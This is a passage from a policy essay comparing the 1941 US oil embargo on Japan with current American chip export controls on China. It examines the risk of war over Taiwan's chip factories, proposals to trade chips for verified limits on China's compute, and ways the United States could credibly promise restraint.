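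However, fear of being cut off had contributed to the expansion. Mulder traces some of that fear to 1935, when the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. Within weeks, German planners were discussing how to make their economy immune to a blockade. He thinks the sanctions had a similar effect in Japan over the following years, though his evidence for Germany is more direct. If he is right, denial imposed on one country can encourage conquest by others that fear the same treatment, years before anyone imposes it on them.

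The embargo may also have been stricter than Roosevelt intended. Under the freeze, Japan needed a licence to buy and pay for each shipment (The Globalist, *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, 2013), so officials could stop the trade by withholding licences. Mulder says that Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury tightened the sanctions on their own initiative in August, while Roosevelt was away meeting Winston Churchill, and made them very hard to lift. In McCormack and Pascoe's terms, this turned a moderate sanction into a severe one.

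A milder policy would have removed Japan's most urgent deadline. It would not have stopped American rearmament, and Mulder notes that American industry and America's allies needed so much raw material by then that exports to Japan would have fallen anyway. A milder policy might have delayed the war by some months. By early 1942, Germany's failure to take Moscow might have made Japan's leaders more cautious, but their own planners thought Japan would have lost its chance to attack by then.

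American officials did not expect an oil embargo to lead to war. Barnhart describes a State Department consensus from 1931 to 1941 that Japan was weaker than it looked and would never risk a war that would ruin its economy. Mulder thinks the success of the 1940 oil embargo on Franco's Spain made Washington more casual about using one against Japan. The officials were right about how badly an embargo would hurt Japan, but they assumed the damage would make it give in.

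Japan could have ended the embargo by withdrawing from China and Indochina, as the October paper recognised, but its government was badly placed to do so. The constitution gave the army and navy control of defence policy, and the prime minister had no say in it. The first of Japan's minimum terms, listed in an appendix to the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, was that America and Britain not obstruct its settlement of the war in China. The services had also not planned properly for the war they were risking. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, another postwar Japanese study, reports that the army and navy ministers gave evasive answers when the Privy Council asked in September 1940 how Japan would fight the United States.

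Fordham suggested in the roundtable that assassinations and other pressures had removed the leaders who might have accepted retreat. Copeland replied that opinions still differed in 1941, that supporters of a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks, and that the emperor and his ministers reluctantly accepted war as the lesser evil. The meeting of 12 October gives some support to both views. The prime minister was willing to discuss withdrawal, as Copeland's account would suggest, but the army's representative could block it. Jeffrey Record's study of the decision, quoted in Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, attributes it to both Japanese pride and the economic destruction threatened by the United States.

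The embargo therefore probably explains why Japan attacked the United States and why it did so in December 1941, but much less about why Japan was willing to go to war over oil. A government that was not already fighting for an empire, or that could have overruled its army, would have had an alternative to war.

### Comparing oil with chips

In October 2023 the investor Ray Dalio said of the American controls, "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). Others have made the same comparison, including the Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, which nonetheless supported the controls.

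Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied his theory to chips two months before the broad controls. He wrote that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, as Japan's position in the 1930s had depended on oil. He advised Washington to reassure Beijing that China would keep receiving the chips, even if it could not have the machines to make them. The United States then restricted both the most advanced chips and the machines, and four years later China has not gone to war over them. This counts only slightly against the analogy, because war was unlikely anyway and China has never been fully cut off.

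The biggest difference between oil and chips is that oil can be burned only once, while a chip can be used for years. Japan's oil stocks would have run out within a year. Suppose chips last five years and a country has equal numbers of every age. After a year with no new chips, it would still have 80 per cent of its chips. If better software reduced the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds in that year, as in an earlier example, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much work as the full stock did before.

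Chip denial harms China slowly, and mostly relative to the United States. Japanese ships and aircraft could not move without fuel, but China's current weapons mostly run on older chips and would work just as well after a complete cut-off. China faces no deadline like the one in Suzuki's forecast, which had Japan's fuel running out by June or July. It does face something like the American build-up that worried Nagano, because American compute is growing faster than China's. Such a relative decline can still lead to war, but it usually leaves a government more time to negotiate or adapt.

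China also has better substitutes than Japan had. Mulder describes how Japan, with German help, built plants in Manchuria and Korea to turn coal into oil, but the process used huge amounts of energy and never met Japan's needs. China can already make some AI chips, although they are worse than Nvidia's and SMIC cannot produce enough. It can also get round the controls, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls porous. Smuggled and rented chips provide nearly half of Chinese AI companies' compute. Japan had no such way round the embargo, because the Americans, the British and the Dutch controlled nearly all the oil it could reach. The leaks make chip controls less effective, but they also make them less like the 1941 embargo. Stricter enforcement, such as the November 2026 rule on rented chips, reduces that difference.

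Conquest could directly relieve Japan's oil shortage, because Japan could pump oil from the wells it captured. Suzuki expected Japan to make full use of the region's resources within two years. A captured chip factory would be far less useful, because it depends on foreign machines, materials and engineers. Copeland also notes that an invasion of Taiwan might destroy the plants.

Nuclear weapons weaken the analogy further. Japan planned to seize what it needed and hold on until the United States settled for less than victory. A state that tried this against a nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation as well as the loss of its conquests. China's own nuclear forces also protect it from much of what Japan feared. Without oil, Japan would soon have been unable to defend itself. China could fall well behind in AI and still deter an invasion, unless AI made it possible to destroy its nuclear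 forces.

The analogy would become much stronger if Chinese leaders believed that American AI was about to do that. They would then face a deadline set by their forecast of American progress rather than by the size of a stockpile. Mulder borrows the historian Christopher Clark's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time is running out, and finds it in several governments before the Second World War, including China's in 1937. Leaders do not have to be right that time is running out, and their adversary may not notice that they believe it. American officials in 1941 knew roughly how much oil Japan had but misjudged what its leaders would do as it ran out.

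Officials who decide on chip export licenses can make the controls harsher than announced, as Acheson and Morgenthau did with the 1941 restrictions on Japan. A president who wanted controls tight enough to slow China without cornering it would have to supervise those licensing decisions closely.

China has fewer options than Japan did in one respect. The United States told Japan what it wanted, and Japan's leaders knew that withdrawing their troops from China would probably have restored their oil. China has no comparable concession to offer, because the United States wants the largest possible technological lead.

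## Chip controls and the risk of war over Taiwan

TSMC makes the chips that the United States is trying to keep from China, most of them in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. If China could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a war that stopped the factories would cut off its supply along with everyone else's. Without that access, China has less to lose from such a war, while American companies would still lose their main supply. Some analysts conclude that chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Others think China would still lose a great deal, or that chips have little to do with its decision whether to attack.

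### Where AI chips come from

Taiwan earns more than 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and makes more than 90 per cent of leading-edge chips, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. *Taiwan at the Core*, by Taiwan's representative in Singapore (Tung, 2026), gives a more recent figure of over 78 per cent for contract chipmaking. An annual AI report covered by the Taipei Times (2026) found that TSMC alone makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips.

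These chips also need advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its high-bandwidth memory in one unit. TSMC essentially controls the main method, called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Domino Theory reports that supply fell about 20 per cent short of demand in June 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of this packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor production. A few factories outside Taiwan might therefore make enough processors for AI, but they could not finish the chips without their own packaging lines.

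TSMC plans to build both in Arizona, at a cost of $265 billion. Its first factory there has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, and the third should make more advanced ones by the end of the decade. TSMC had begun preparing the site for a fourth by July, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It broke ground on a fifth on 4 December.

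The first Arizona packaging plant is still in early construction. In January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson noted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that chips made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The Stimson Center expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. So for several more years, a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off most of the American supply of new AI chips. Existing data centres would keep running but could hardly grow.

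### How denial could lower the cost of an attack

Taiwan's leaders sometimes describe American and Chinese dependence on the island's chips as a "silicon shield" against invasion, as Defense Priorities notes. Thompson has warned since 2020 that export controls weaken this shield. When the first Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC that year, he wrote that cutting China off would diminish "the deterrent value of TSMC's operations". In March 2022 he added that China would lose this reason for restraint once it had its own technology, which Econlib later discussed as an unintended consequence of sanctions. Three weeks after the broad controls of October 2022, he asked in Stratechery's *Chips and China* what use TSMC would be to China if China could not get its advanced chips. He still doubted that war would follow, because the two economies were so intertwined.

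Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would have lost 30 units if Taiwan's factories had stopped before the controls, but would lose only 15 now because it would lose mainly ordinary chips. The AI boom has meanwhile raised the American loss from 30 to 40. China counts each unit its rival loses as a gain of half a unit, and the other harms of war, such as casualties, sanctions and the risk of escalation, total 100.

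| | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's loss if the factories stop | 30 | 15 |
| American loss if the factories stop | 30 | 40 |
| Value of the American loss to China | 15 | 20 |
| Net effect of the stoppage on China | loss of 15 | gain of 5 |
| Other costs of war to China | 100 | 100 |
| Gain China would need for war to pay | 115 | 95 |

For Beijing, the stoppage has changed from a loss in war into a small gain. Three quarters of the change comes from the controls and the rest from growing American use of AI. But Beijing's other losses from war would be much larger, so the controls change its decision only if it values an attack at between 95 and 115 units, meaning it was already close to attacking.

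The conclusion also depends on whether the United States would lose more than China. Finviz cites a report commissioned by the American chip industry in 2022, which warned that a blockade of Taiwan could cut American output by 11 per cent and Chinese output by 16 per cent. On those figures, the damage would appeal to China only if it valued each percentage point of American loss at about one and a half points of its own. But the estimate predates the boom in AI data centres, and a blockade would interrupt other trade as well as chips.

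A war over Taiwan could hurt the United States more than the attention to AI suggests, because it could also cut off the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances. TSMC keeps its old factories running for decades, whereas Intel sold or re-equipped its own. Thompson noted that in 2019 the United States made 9 per cent of the world's chips above 45 nanometres and 6 per cent of those between 28 and 45. China made 23 and 19 per cent, and he thought its shares had since risen to over 35 and nearly 30 per cent. China is therefore becoming better able than the United States to replace the ordinary chips that Taiwan makes.

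Thompson also argued in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position relative to the United States improves every year. If the United States develops AI that matters in war and China cannot get the chips to follow, waiting no longer helps China, and it would be prudent for it to move "sooner rather than later". This is a preventive motive, and it corresponds to the case in which denying chips reverses a shift in power.

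He proposes selling China the best Nvidia chips and letting Huawei use TSMC again, while tightening the ban on chipmaking equipment. China would then depend on Taiwan for longer, but only if Beijing accepts that dependence. By June 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but few of the chips have arrived, partly because Beijing is trying to do without them. China may be less willing to depend on Taiwan now than it was before 2020. If so, lifting the controls would restore only part of the deterrent.

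### What China would still lose

In *The Chain of Peace* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Pham and Scholten argue that the silicon shield consists of much more than TSMC. They think trade deters war when a country cannot get the goods elsewhere, and that the volume of trade matters much less. Russia, for example, found other buyers for its energy after it invaded Ukraine. Chipmaking depends on a series of chokepoints, where one firm or country has a near-monopoly on something essential. TSMC's most advanced lines need ASML's machines, which need German lasers and optics. Most of the design software is American, and specialty chemicals come from Japan.

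An invader that captured the factories therefore could not run them without these suppliers. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten say that if TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour an invasion.

This is a good reason not to seize the factories, but it does not protect them from an attacker who wants them to stop working. A remote switch that disabled them would help that attacker. To deter such an attack, the suppliers must be able to hurt China's own industry, and they can. SMIC's 7-nanometre production relies almost entirely on Western equipment, according to Thompson. Even China's toolmakers buy power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, Japanese and European firms. China would risk losing all of this, along with imports of ordinary chips, whatever its reason for attacking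 Taiwan.

But a threat to cut off supplies works only while China still receives them. Pham and Scholten agree with Thompson that controls use up this leverage in peacetime, because each new restriction gives China a reason to replace another supplier. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They concede that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years might prefer to keep the technological lead now and accept a weaker deterrent later.

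Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wants to preserve the same dependence by restricting more equipment. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a 2023 chapter for the Hoover Institution, he proposed blocking machines for making 28-nanometre chips as well as advanced ones, and considered blocking the parts that Chinese toolmakers import. He would let most finished chips through, except those for missiles, supercomputers and other military and surveillance systems. His aim is to keep China from gaining OPEC-like power over the supply of chips, not to cut off its access to them.

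Thompson and Pottinger disagree about how dangerous Chinese AI would be, but both would sell China many chips while withholding the means to make them. A country that buys its chips has more to lose from a war than one that makes its own. Since 2022 American policy has restricted both the chips and the machines that make them, so it deters China less in this way than either proposal would. The deterrent would not last indefinitely under either proposal. Pottinger accepts that controls tend to delay a rival's progress rather than stop it, and Chinese factories are already testing lithography machines of the kind he wanted to withhold.

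### Sovereignty, military odds and American commitment

Pottinger thinks chips are "unlikely to be a primary factor" in a decision to invade, and that Beijing does not yet fear a silicon shield. China claimed Taiwan for decades before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, and would still claim it if every chip factory moved to Arizona. In Pottinger's account, Xi Jinping would have to be optimistic enough to believe that war could achieve more than peaceful means at a manageable cost. Doubts about chip supplies would be one of several reasons for him to hesitate.

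Chip denial could also make an invasion less likely to succeed. Pottinger cites a 2021 report that American chip technology had helped China overtake the United States in hypersonic weapons. Phytium, one of the companies involved in military supercomputing, designed processors and had TSMC make them, so a Taiwanese factory may have contributed to weapons that China could use against Taiwan. Denial takes years to have an effect because most current weapons run on older chips.

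Even a modest drop in Beijing's chance of winning could outweigh the reduced harm it would suffer from losing the factories. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 200 units and thinks an invasion has a 55 per cent chance of success, which makes an attack worth 110. With the figures in the table, an attack had to be worth 115 before the controls but only 95 now, so Beijing would not have attacked then but would attack now. If denial also reduced the chance of success to 47 per cent, an attack would be worth 94 and Beijing would again hold back.

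American commitment could have a similar effect. The United States has more reason to defend Taiwan as its economy depends more on the island's chips, and Thompson thinks Taiwan's government values TSMC partly for that reason. If American intervention would lower China's payoff from an attack by a further 100 units, making intervention 20 percentage points more likely would cancel the whole change in the table. The growing American stake in Taiwan could therefore deter an attack as well as encourage one.

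Building factories in Arizona weakens both effects. Pham and Scholten fear that an America with enough chips of its own would be less willing to fight for Taiwan. They still support some TSMC production in Arizona, as long as the United States does not try to move the whole supply chain home. Pottinger also wants TSMC to diversify, to reduce its exposure to Chinese coercion.

### Seizing, disabling or unifying

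The importance of chip denial depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker might want to seize the factories and use them, disable them so that nobody can use them, or bring Taiwan under Beijing's rule for reasons unrelated to chips.

Denying China chips makes Taiwan's factories more attractive to seize, because China can no longer buy what they produce. In 2021 a nationalist Chinese commentator, Cai Jianrong, listed the chance to nationalise TSMC among ten benefits of taking Taiwan. But conquest would not give China working factories, whereas it did give Japan working oil wells. Pottinger expects the factories to produce little even after a quick victory that left the buildings undamaged, because they need Taiwanese staff and daily support from foreign companies.

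*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) examines a takeover without an invasion. TSMC might keep more of its staff that way, but foreign suppliers could still withdraw, and Washington could extend its controls on machinery and technical help to the factories. Denying China chips therefore increases its desire to seize TSMC much more than its chances of success, and the main danger is that leaders in Beijing share Cai's mistake.

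Denying China chips most directly affects its motive to disable the factories, which it could do without landing an army or operating them. In *TSMC Risk*, Thompson argues that if only the United States had militarily decisive AI, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board" with missiles. Such an attack would be a preventive strike on America's future compute. It might also seem less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing data centres on American soil, although the United States might fight for Taiwan anyway.

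Destroying the factories would not remove the American lead, because existing chips would keep working. If the United States had six times China's compute and got no new chips, China would catch up in about two and a half years if its own compute doubled every year. It would probably take longer, because nearly half of Chinese AI companies' compute comes from rented and smuggled chips, which are also largely made by TSMC. Because of these leaks in the controls, China still has some interest in keeping the factories open, which stricter enforcement would reduce.

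China will probably gain less from disabling TSMC's factories in Taiwan once the plants in Arizona can package their own chips and make more of the advanced ones. A Chinese government considering such a strike would therefore have a reason to act in the next few years. But it would have to destroy the most valuable industry on an island it wants to govern, where chips account for about a fifth of GDP, and it would put unification at risk by starting a war for another purpose. A missile strike on the factories therefore makes sense for Beijing only if it fears American AI more than it wants an intact Taiwan.

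If Beijing attacked to achieve unification, the loss of the factories would be a side effect. Denial reduces the harm of that loss to China, as in the table, but does not change the reason for the war. A blockade could also serve unification, and it could stop chip exports without destroying the factories. China could then offer to let exports resume in return for concessions, so it could benefit from the chips even if it could not buy them.

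### Evidence from Chinese policy

The Chinese policies of 2025 and 2026 that Pham and Scholten describe relate only indirectly to the use of force. China's current five-year plan presents self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI as strategic independence. China has also used export controls on rare earths as leverage, partly to pursue unification with Taiwan, and in 2025 it extended them to companies outside its borders. In March 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, courted European governments, whose companies control several of the chokepoints.

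A government would want its own chip industry whether it was preparing for war or only trying to escape an embargo, so the plan does not show which aim Beijing had. A 2020 address in which Xi called for tightening other countries' dependence on Chinese supply chains is similarly ambiguous. He described this dependence as a deterrent against foreigners who might cut off China's supplies, but Pottinger observes that Beijing also uses it to coerce other countries. Cai's video links chips to an invasion most explicitly, but it gives one commentator's opinion and predates the broad controls.

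Four years without a war provide little evidence about whether the controls have raised or lowered the risk. If the controls had doubled the yearly chance of an attack on Taiwan from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of four years of peace would have fallen only from 96 to 92 per cent.

Thompson's most serious warning is also about conditions that do not yet exist. China still gets TSMC's chips through licences, rentals and smuggling, and the United States does not have AI that could decide a war. Both he and his critics would have predicted peace so far, so it does not show who is right.

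## Trading chips for limits, and promises by the leading state

Chip denial deals with the commitment problem by limiting how strong China can become, whether or not China agrees. A negotiated limit might do the same with less harm to both sides. An agreement might also have to bind the United States, because if denial succeeds, Chinese leaders will wonder whether a stronger rival will keep its word.

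### Bargaining over future strength

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not offer to grow less if its growth would provoke an attack. Most models of preventive war treat future strength as fixed and let states bargain only over the prize. In Chadefaux's model, an offer also divides the resources that determine who would win a war in the next round. With that option the two states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. A state that has scrapped its new battleships cannot threaten anyone with them, so its rival does not have to rely on an unenforceable promise to demand little once it is strong.

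In the running example, the rival's jump in strength from 0.4 to 0.7 leads to a war worth 6.4 to it. If the rival limited its rise to 0.68 and let the other side have all of today's prize, peace would be worth about 10.3 to it, about 60 per cent more than it could expect from the war.

States have often bargained this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fast-growing American navy in particular and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 the European Coal and Steel Community put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. The authority had no force of its own, but it could give early warning if either country broke the rules. The arrangement also allowed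 Germany's economy to keep growing.

These cases show that such bargains are possible, but it is harder to tell whether they prevented wars. Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace anyway, and Japan, which also signed the naval treaty, attacked both within twenty years. Chadefaux thinks the known cases understate how often states limit themselves, because a government that expects a hostile reaction may quietly decide not to build.

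### Why such bargains fail

Some kinds of power cannot be divided into small amounts. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the state itself has reason to fear how power will shift.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, had already shown why the size of the steps matters. In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the share each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. They avoid war unless a small transfer changes the odds abruptly, because otherwise one of them can always find a demand that the other would rather grant than fight over. Fearon imagines two capitals on opposite sides of a river, where a state that loses any of its bank is sure to lose a war. He suggests the Golan Heights as a real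 example of such territory.

Gradual concessions can also end badly for the state that makes them. When a little more territory brings a lot more military strength, the weaker state in Fearon's model keeps conceding until it has almost nothing left. If compute worked like this, selling chips in small batches might avoid a war but still leave the seller unable to resist the buyer's demands.

Fearon assumed that both states value the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war can return if they do not and if they are bargaining over something that provides both wealth and power, as compute does. A patient rising state will give up a lot today because it expects to recover it later, but an impatient one will not. In the running example, a rival that expects to reach 0.68 would rather fight than hand over today's prize if its discount factor is below about 0.59. If a round lasts ten years, a discount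 factor of 0.59 means discounting the future by only about 5 per cent a year.

Concessions to one rival can also weaken a state against others. If China limited its AI to reassure Washington, it would have less AI to use in a dispute with India or Japan. Domestic politics is another obstacle. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty that many on the right and in the army considered treason, and an assassin later tried to kill him. Even if the public accepts an agreement, a new leader may abandon it.

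### An exchange of chips for limits

Chips suit this kind of bargain better than most sources of power. A supplier can deliver them in small batches and stop if the buyer breaks the terms, and inspectors can count them. Chipmaking machines are less suitable, because each one China receives could keep producing chips for years after the supplier stopped selling.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that it met agreed safeguards for AI. The exporting countries would give each chip an identity number and record every transfer, beginning with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits and, later, on-chip features that could confirm a chip's location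 or let someone disable it remotely. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a buyer has a continuing reason to comply.

Belfield expected China to stay out of the agency, but Washington could offer it a similar exchange directly. The IFP forecast that Chinese companies would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 if they could not rent chips abroad. Washington might offer to raise this to 8 million through monthly deliveries. In return, China would accept 8 million as a ceiling, register all its advanced chips, including smuggled and Chinese-made ones, and admit inspectors to its large data centres. China would get a third more compute, and the United States could check China's total instead of relying on rough estimates of smuggled chips. If the ceiling then rose in step with American compute, it would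 limit the power shift without reversing it.

Stopping deliveries would be a slow punishment, because China would keep the chips it already had. The most capable models take months to train, so a developer could finish a forbidden training run before it felt the shortage. Shutting down the chips remotely would work faster, but Beijing would have to trust Washington not to do so in an unrelated dispute.

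China's own factories would gradually make the American chips less valuable. In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found smuggling to be minor and Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away. Smuggling has since turned out to be substantial, and China has begun testing its own lithography machines.

Inspectors would also have to find chips that China had not declared and work out how it was using the declared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the American controls already depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses its chips, detect diversion through other countries and block access through the cloud. The controls provide none of these abilities. Trading chips for limits would require them even more, because Washington would be adding to China's compute based on the inspectors' reports.

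This example uses invented numbers to show how these problems combine with an unreliable supplier. Suppose this year's American chips are worth 10 units more to China than the chips it could make itself, and that this advantage shrinks by 2 units a year as its factories improve. If China breaks the limits after this year's delivery, it loses later deliveries worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. The table gives the present value of those deliveries, using a discount factor of 0.95.

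| Circumstances | Value of the deliveries China would risk |
|---|---|
| Reliable supplier, and inspectors are sure to notice a breach | 18.1 |
| Inspectors would notice a breach only half the time | 9.0 |
| Washington has a 30 per cent chance each year of ending the deal anyway | 9.5 |
| Weak inspection and an unreliable supplier | 4.8 |
| Reliable supplier and sure detection, but two years later | 5.6 |

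If breaking the limits would gain China 8 units, the deal survives weak inspection or an unreliable supplier, but not both. It also fails after two more years of progress in Chinese factories, even if everything else works. If a breach could bring a decisive strategic advantage, it would be worth far more than 18 units, so the threat to stop deliveries would not deter China. The exchange is therefore better suited to limiting a gradual military build-up than to preventing a final dash for superintelligence.

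### The H20 and H200 sales

Washington has recently used chips to bargain, but not for limits of this kind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the Trump administration relaxed its controls on the H200 while putting a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. The tariff raises revenue but does not restrict what China does with AI.

The sales still give some idea of how an exchange might go. Beijing restricted the H20 and has tried to do without the H200. A government that turns down chips offered for sale seems unlikely to admit inspectors to get them. But Chinese companies still go to great lengths to smuggle and rent chips, so there is demand. Beijing may have held back partly because it did not expect the supply to last, since Washington had restricted H20 exports and then relented about three months later.

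Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Trump scrapped Biden's broad rule on chip exports, then loosened controls on particular chips while Congress pushed to tighten them. A Chinese negotiator would have to ask whether both Congress and the next president would honour the president's deal.

Chatham House also argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, for much the same reasons as the critics discussed earlier. It proposes adding limits on training and checks on who uses advanced models, including through the cloud. But even if controls alone cannot stop China's progress, an exchange only requires that China value the chips more than what it would give up for them. Moonshot expects that its releases would take twice as long without overseas compute, which suggests that the chips are still worth a lot. If their value is falling, Washington should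 bargain soon rather than not at all.

The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April according to Chatham House, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Its supporters want to tighten export controls, but the same tracking would help inspectors enforce a deal that trades chips for limits.

### When the United States has to make the promise

If chip controls work too well, the United States becomes the rising state and China has the motive to attack. This could be more dangerous than a power shift in China's favor. Chadefaux expects autocracies to be more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the worst combination, though he warns that nobody can observe patience directly.

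Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. They define "restraint" as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest because a war with China would be disastrous even if the United States won. During the Cold War, too, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

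The promise would have to come from the government, although private companies are building the AI. Patell and Guest expect the government to buy military capabilities from these companies, and they note that rivals may not distinguish between the two. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took it as a sign of American state power.

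Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may do little to deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. A president may sincerely intend restraint, but a successor may not, and the same president may think differently once domination is within reach. Frequent changes in American chip policy since 2025 give Beijing reason to worry about this second problem.

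### Four kinds of costly signal

Promises are easy to make, so theorists look for signals that require some sacrifice from the sender. Patell and Guest take four kinds of signal from earlier research, which is mostly about showing a willingness to fight, and ask whether each could show restraint.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not object, and other states may be too weak to retaliate |
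| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Their model shows why sunk costs fail to reassure China. China does not know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage. Suppose that war would do the United States 20 units of harm and that an aggressive government would gain 50 units from domination. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 units to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 70, because peace also gives it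 the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so China cannot use it to tell which kind of government it faces.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the government loses something only if it breaks its promise. In this example, a loss of at least 50 units would make even an aggressive government keep its word, so China would not need to know which kind of government it faced. A large enough penalty is hard to find, especially if AI raises the value of domination to 500.

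In the model, the more harm China would suffer by attacking, the more doubt about future American leaders it could tolerate, so nuclear deterrence makes weak promises more useful. If attacking would do China 20 units of harm and American domination would do it 100, China holds back as long as it sees no more than a 20 per cent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. If attacking would do it 80 units of harm because it might lead to nuclear war, China could tolerate a chance of up to 80 per cent.

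Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over, as a reducible cost. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay there indefinitely without going to waste, whereas Washington would eventually want money back. But making the promise credible might take more chips than the United States would be willing to risk. A United States strong enough to dominate China might also be able to recover the chips by force, though the host could make that harder by destroying them as soon as an attack on China began.

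### Putting domination out of reach

The United States could try to make it impossible for itself to dominate other countries, instead of giving itself more to lose by doing so. Patell and Guest call such commitments foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help use them against other countries. If rivals believed such a guarantee, it would reassure them completely.

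Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a trained model can remove its safeguards cheaply. China would also have to be sure the United States had no undeclared systems, which might require tracking much of the compute on American soil. Chinese inspectors looking for American chips would then face the same problem of hidden use as in the exchange of chips for limits. Even an AI that looked harmless could invent technologies with military uses or help build an unrestricted successor.

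Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that would work only after an enemy attacked, and systems that would disable American data centres automatically if the United States struck first. They recognise that Washington is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. Both arrangements would also give each side a reason to look for ways to fool the sensors.

The more practical proposals are modest. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by AI-enabled weapons.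 Regular diplomacy could help with the type shift problem by giving rivals fresh evidence of American intentions, although a sudden change in its tone could alarm them.

### Where reassurance could work

Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to make a credible promise if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to exploit it. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which Chinese leaders are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and how the United States would use it.

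Suppose China puts these chances at 60, 70 and 60 per cent. The overall risk of domination is then about 25 per cent, which is too high if China can tolerate only 20 per cent. Modest reassurance that lowered the last figure to 45 per cent would bring the overall risk down to 19 per cent, and China would hold back. If China were certain of the first two, the last figure would have to fall to 20 per cent, and the same reassurance would be far too weak.

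Chip denial works against this kind of reassurance. If stricter controls raised the chance of a decisive US advantage from 70 to 90 per cent, the risk would climb back to 24 per cent even with the reassurance. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to last only until rivals catch up, but denial is meant to delay that.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. He accepts that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough. He therefore also wants the United States to gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and, above all, make its society and data centres more resilient, so that an attacker could not expect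 to escape retaliation.

The proposal depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. Mazarr thinks both governments currently see the competition this way. If they are right, they can test each other's promises over many small steps, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. But the proposal fits poorly with strict chip denial, because it relies on each side feeling safe from falling decisively behind, and American policy aims to put China as far behind as possible.

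### Trust, sabotage and limits on both sides

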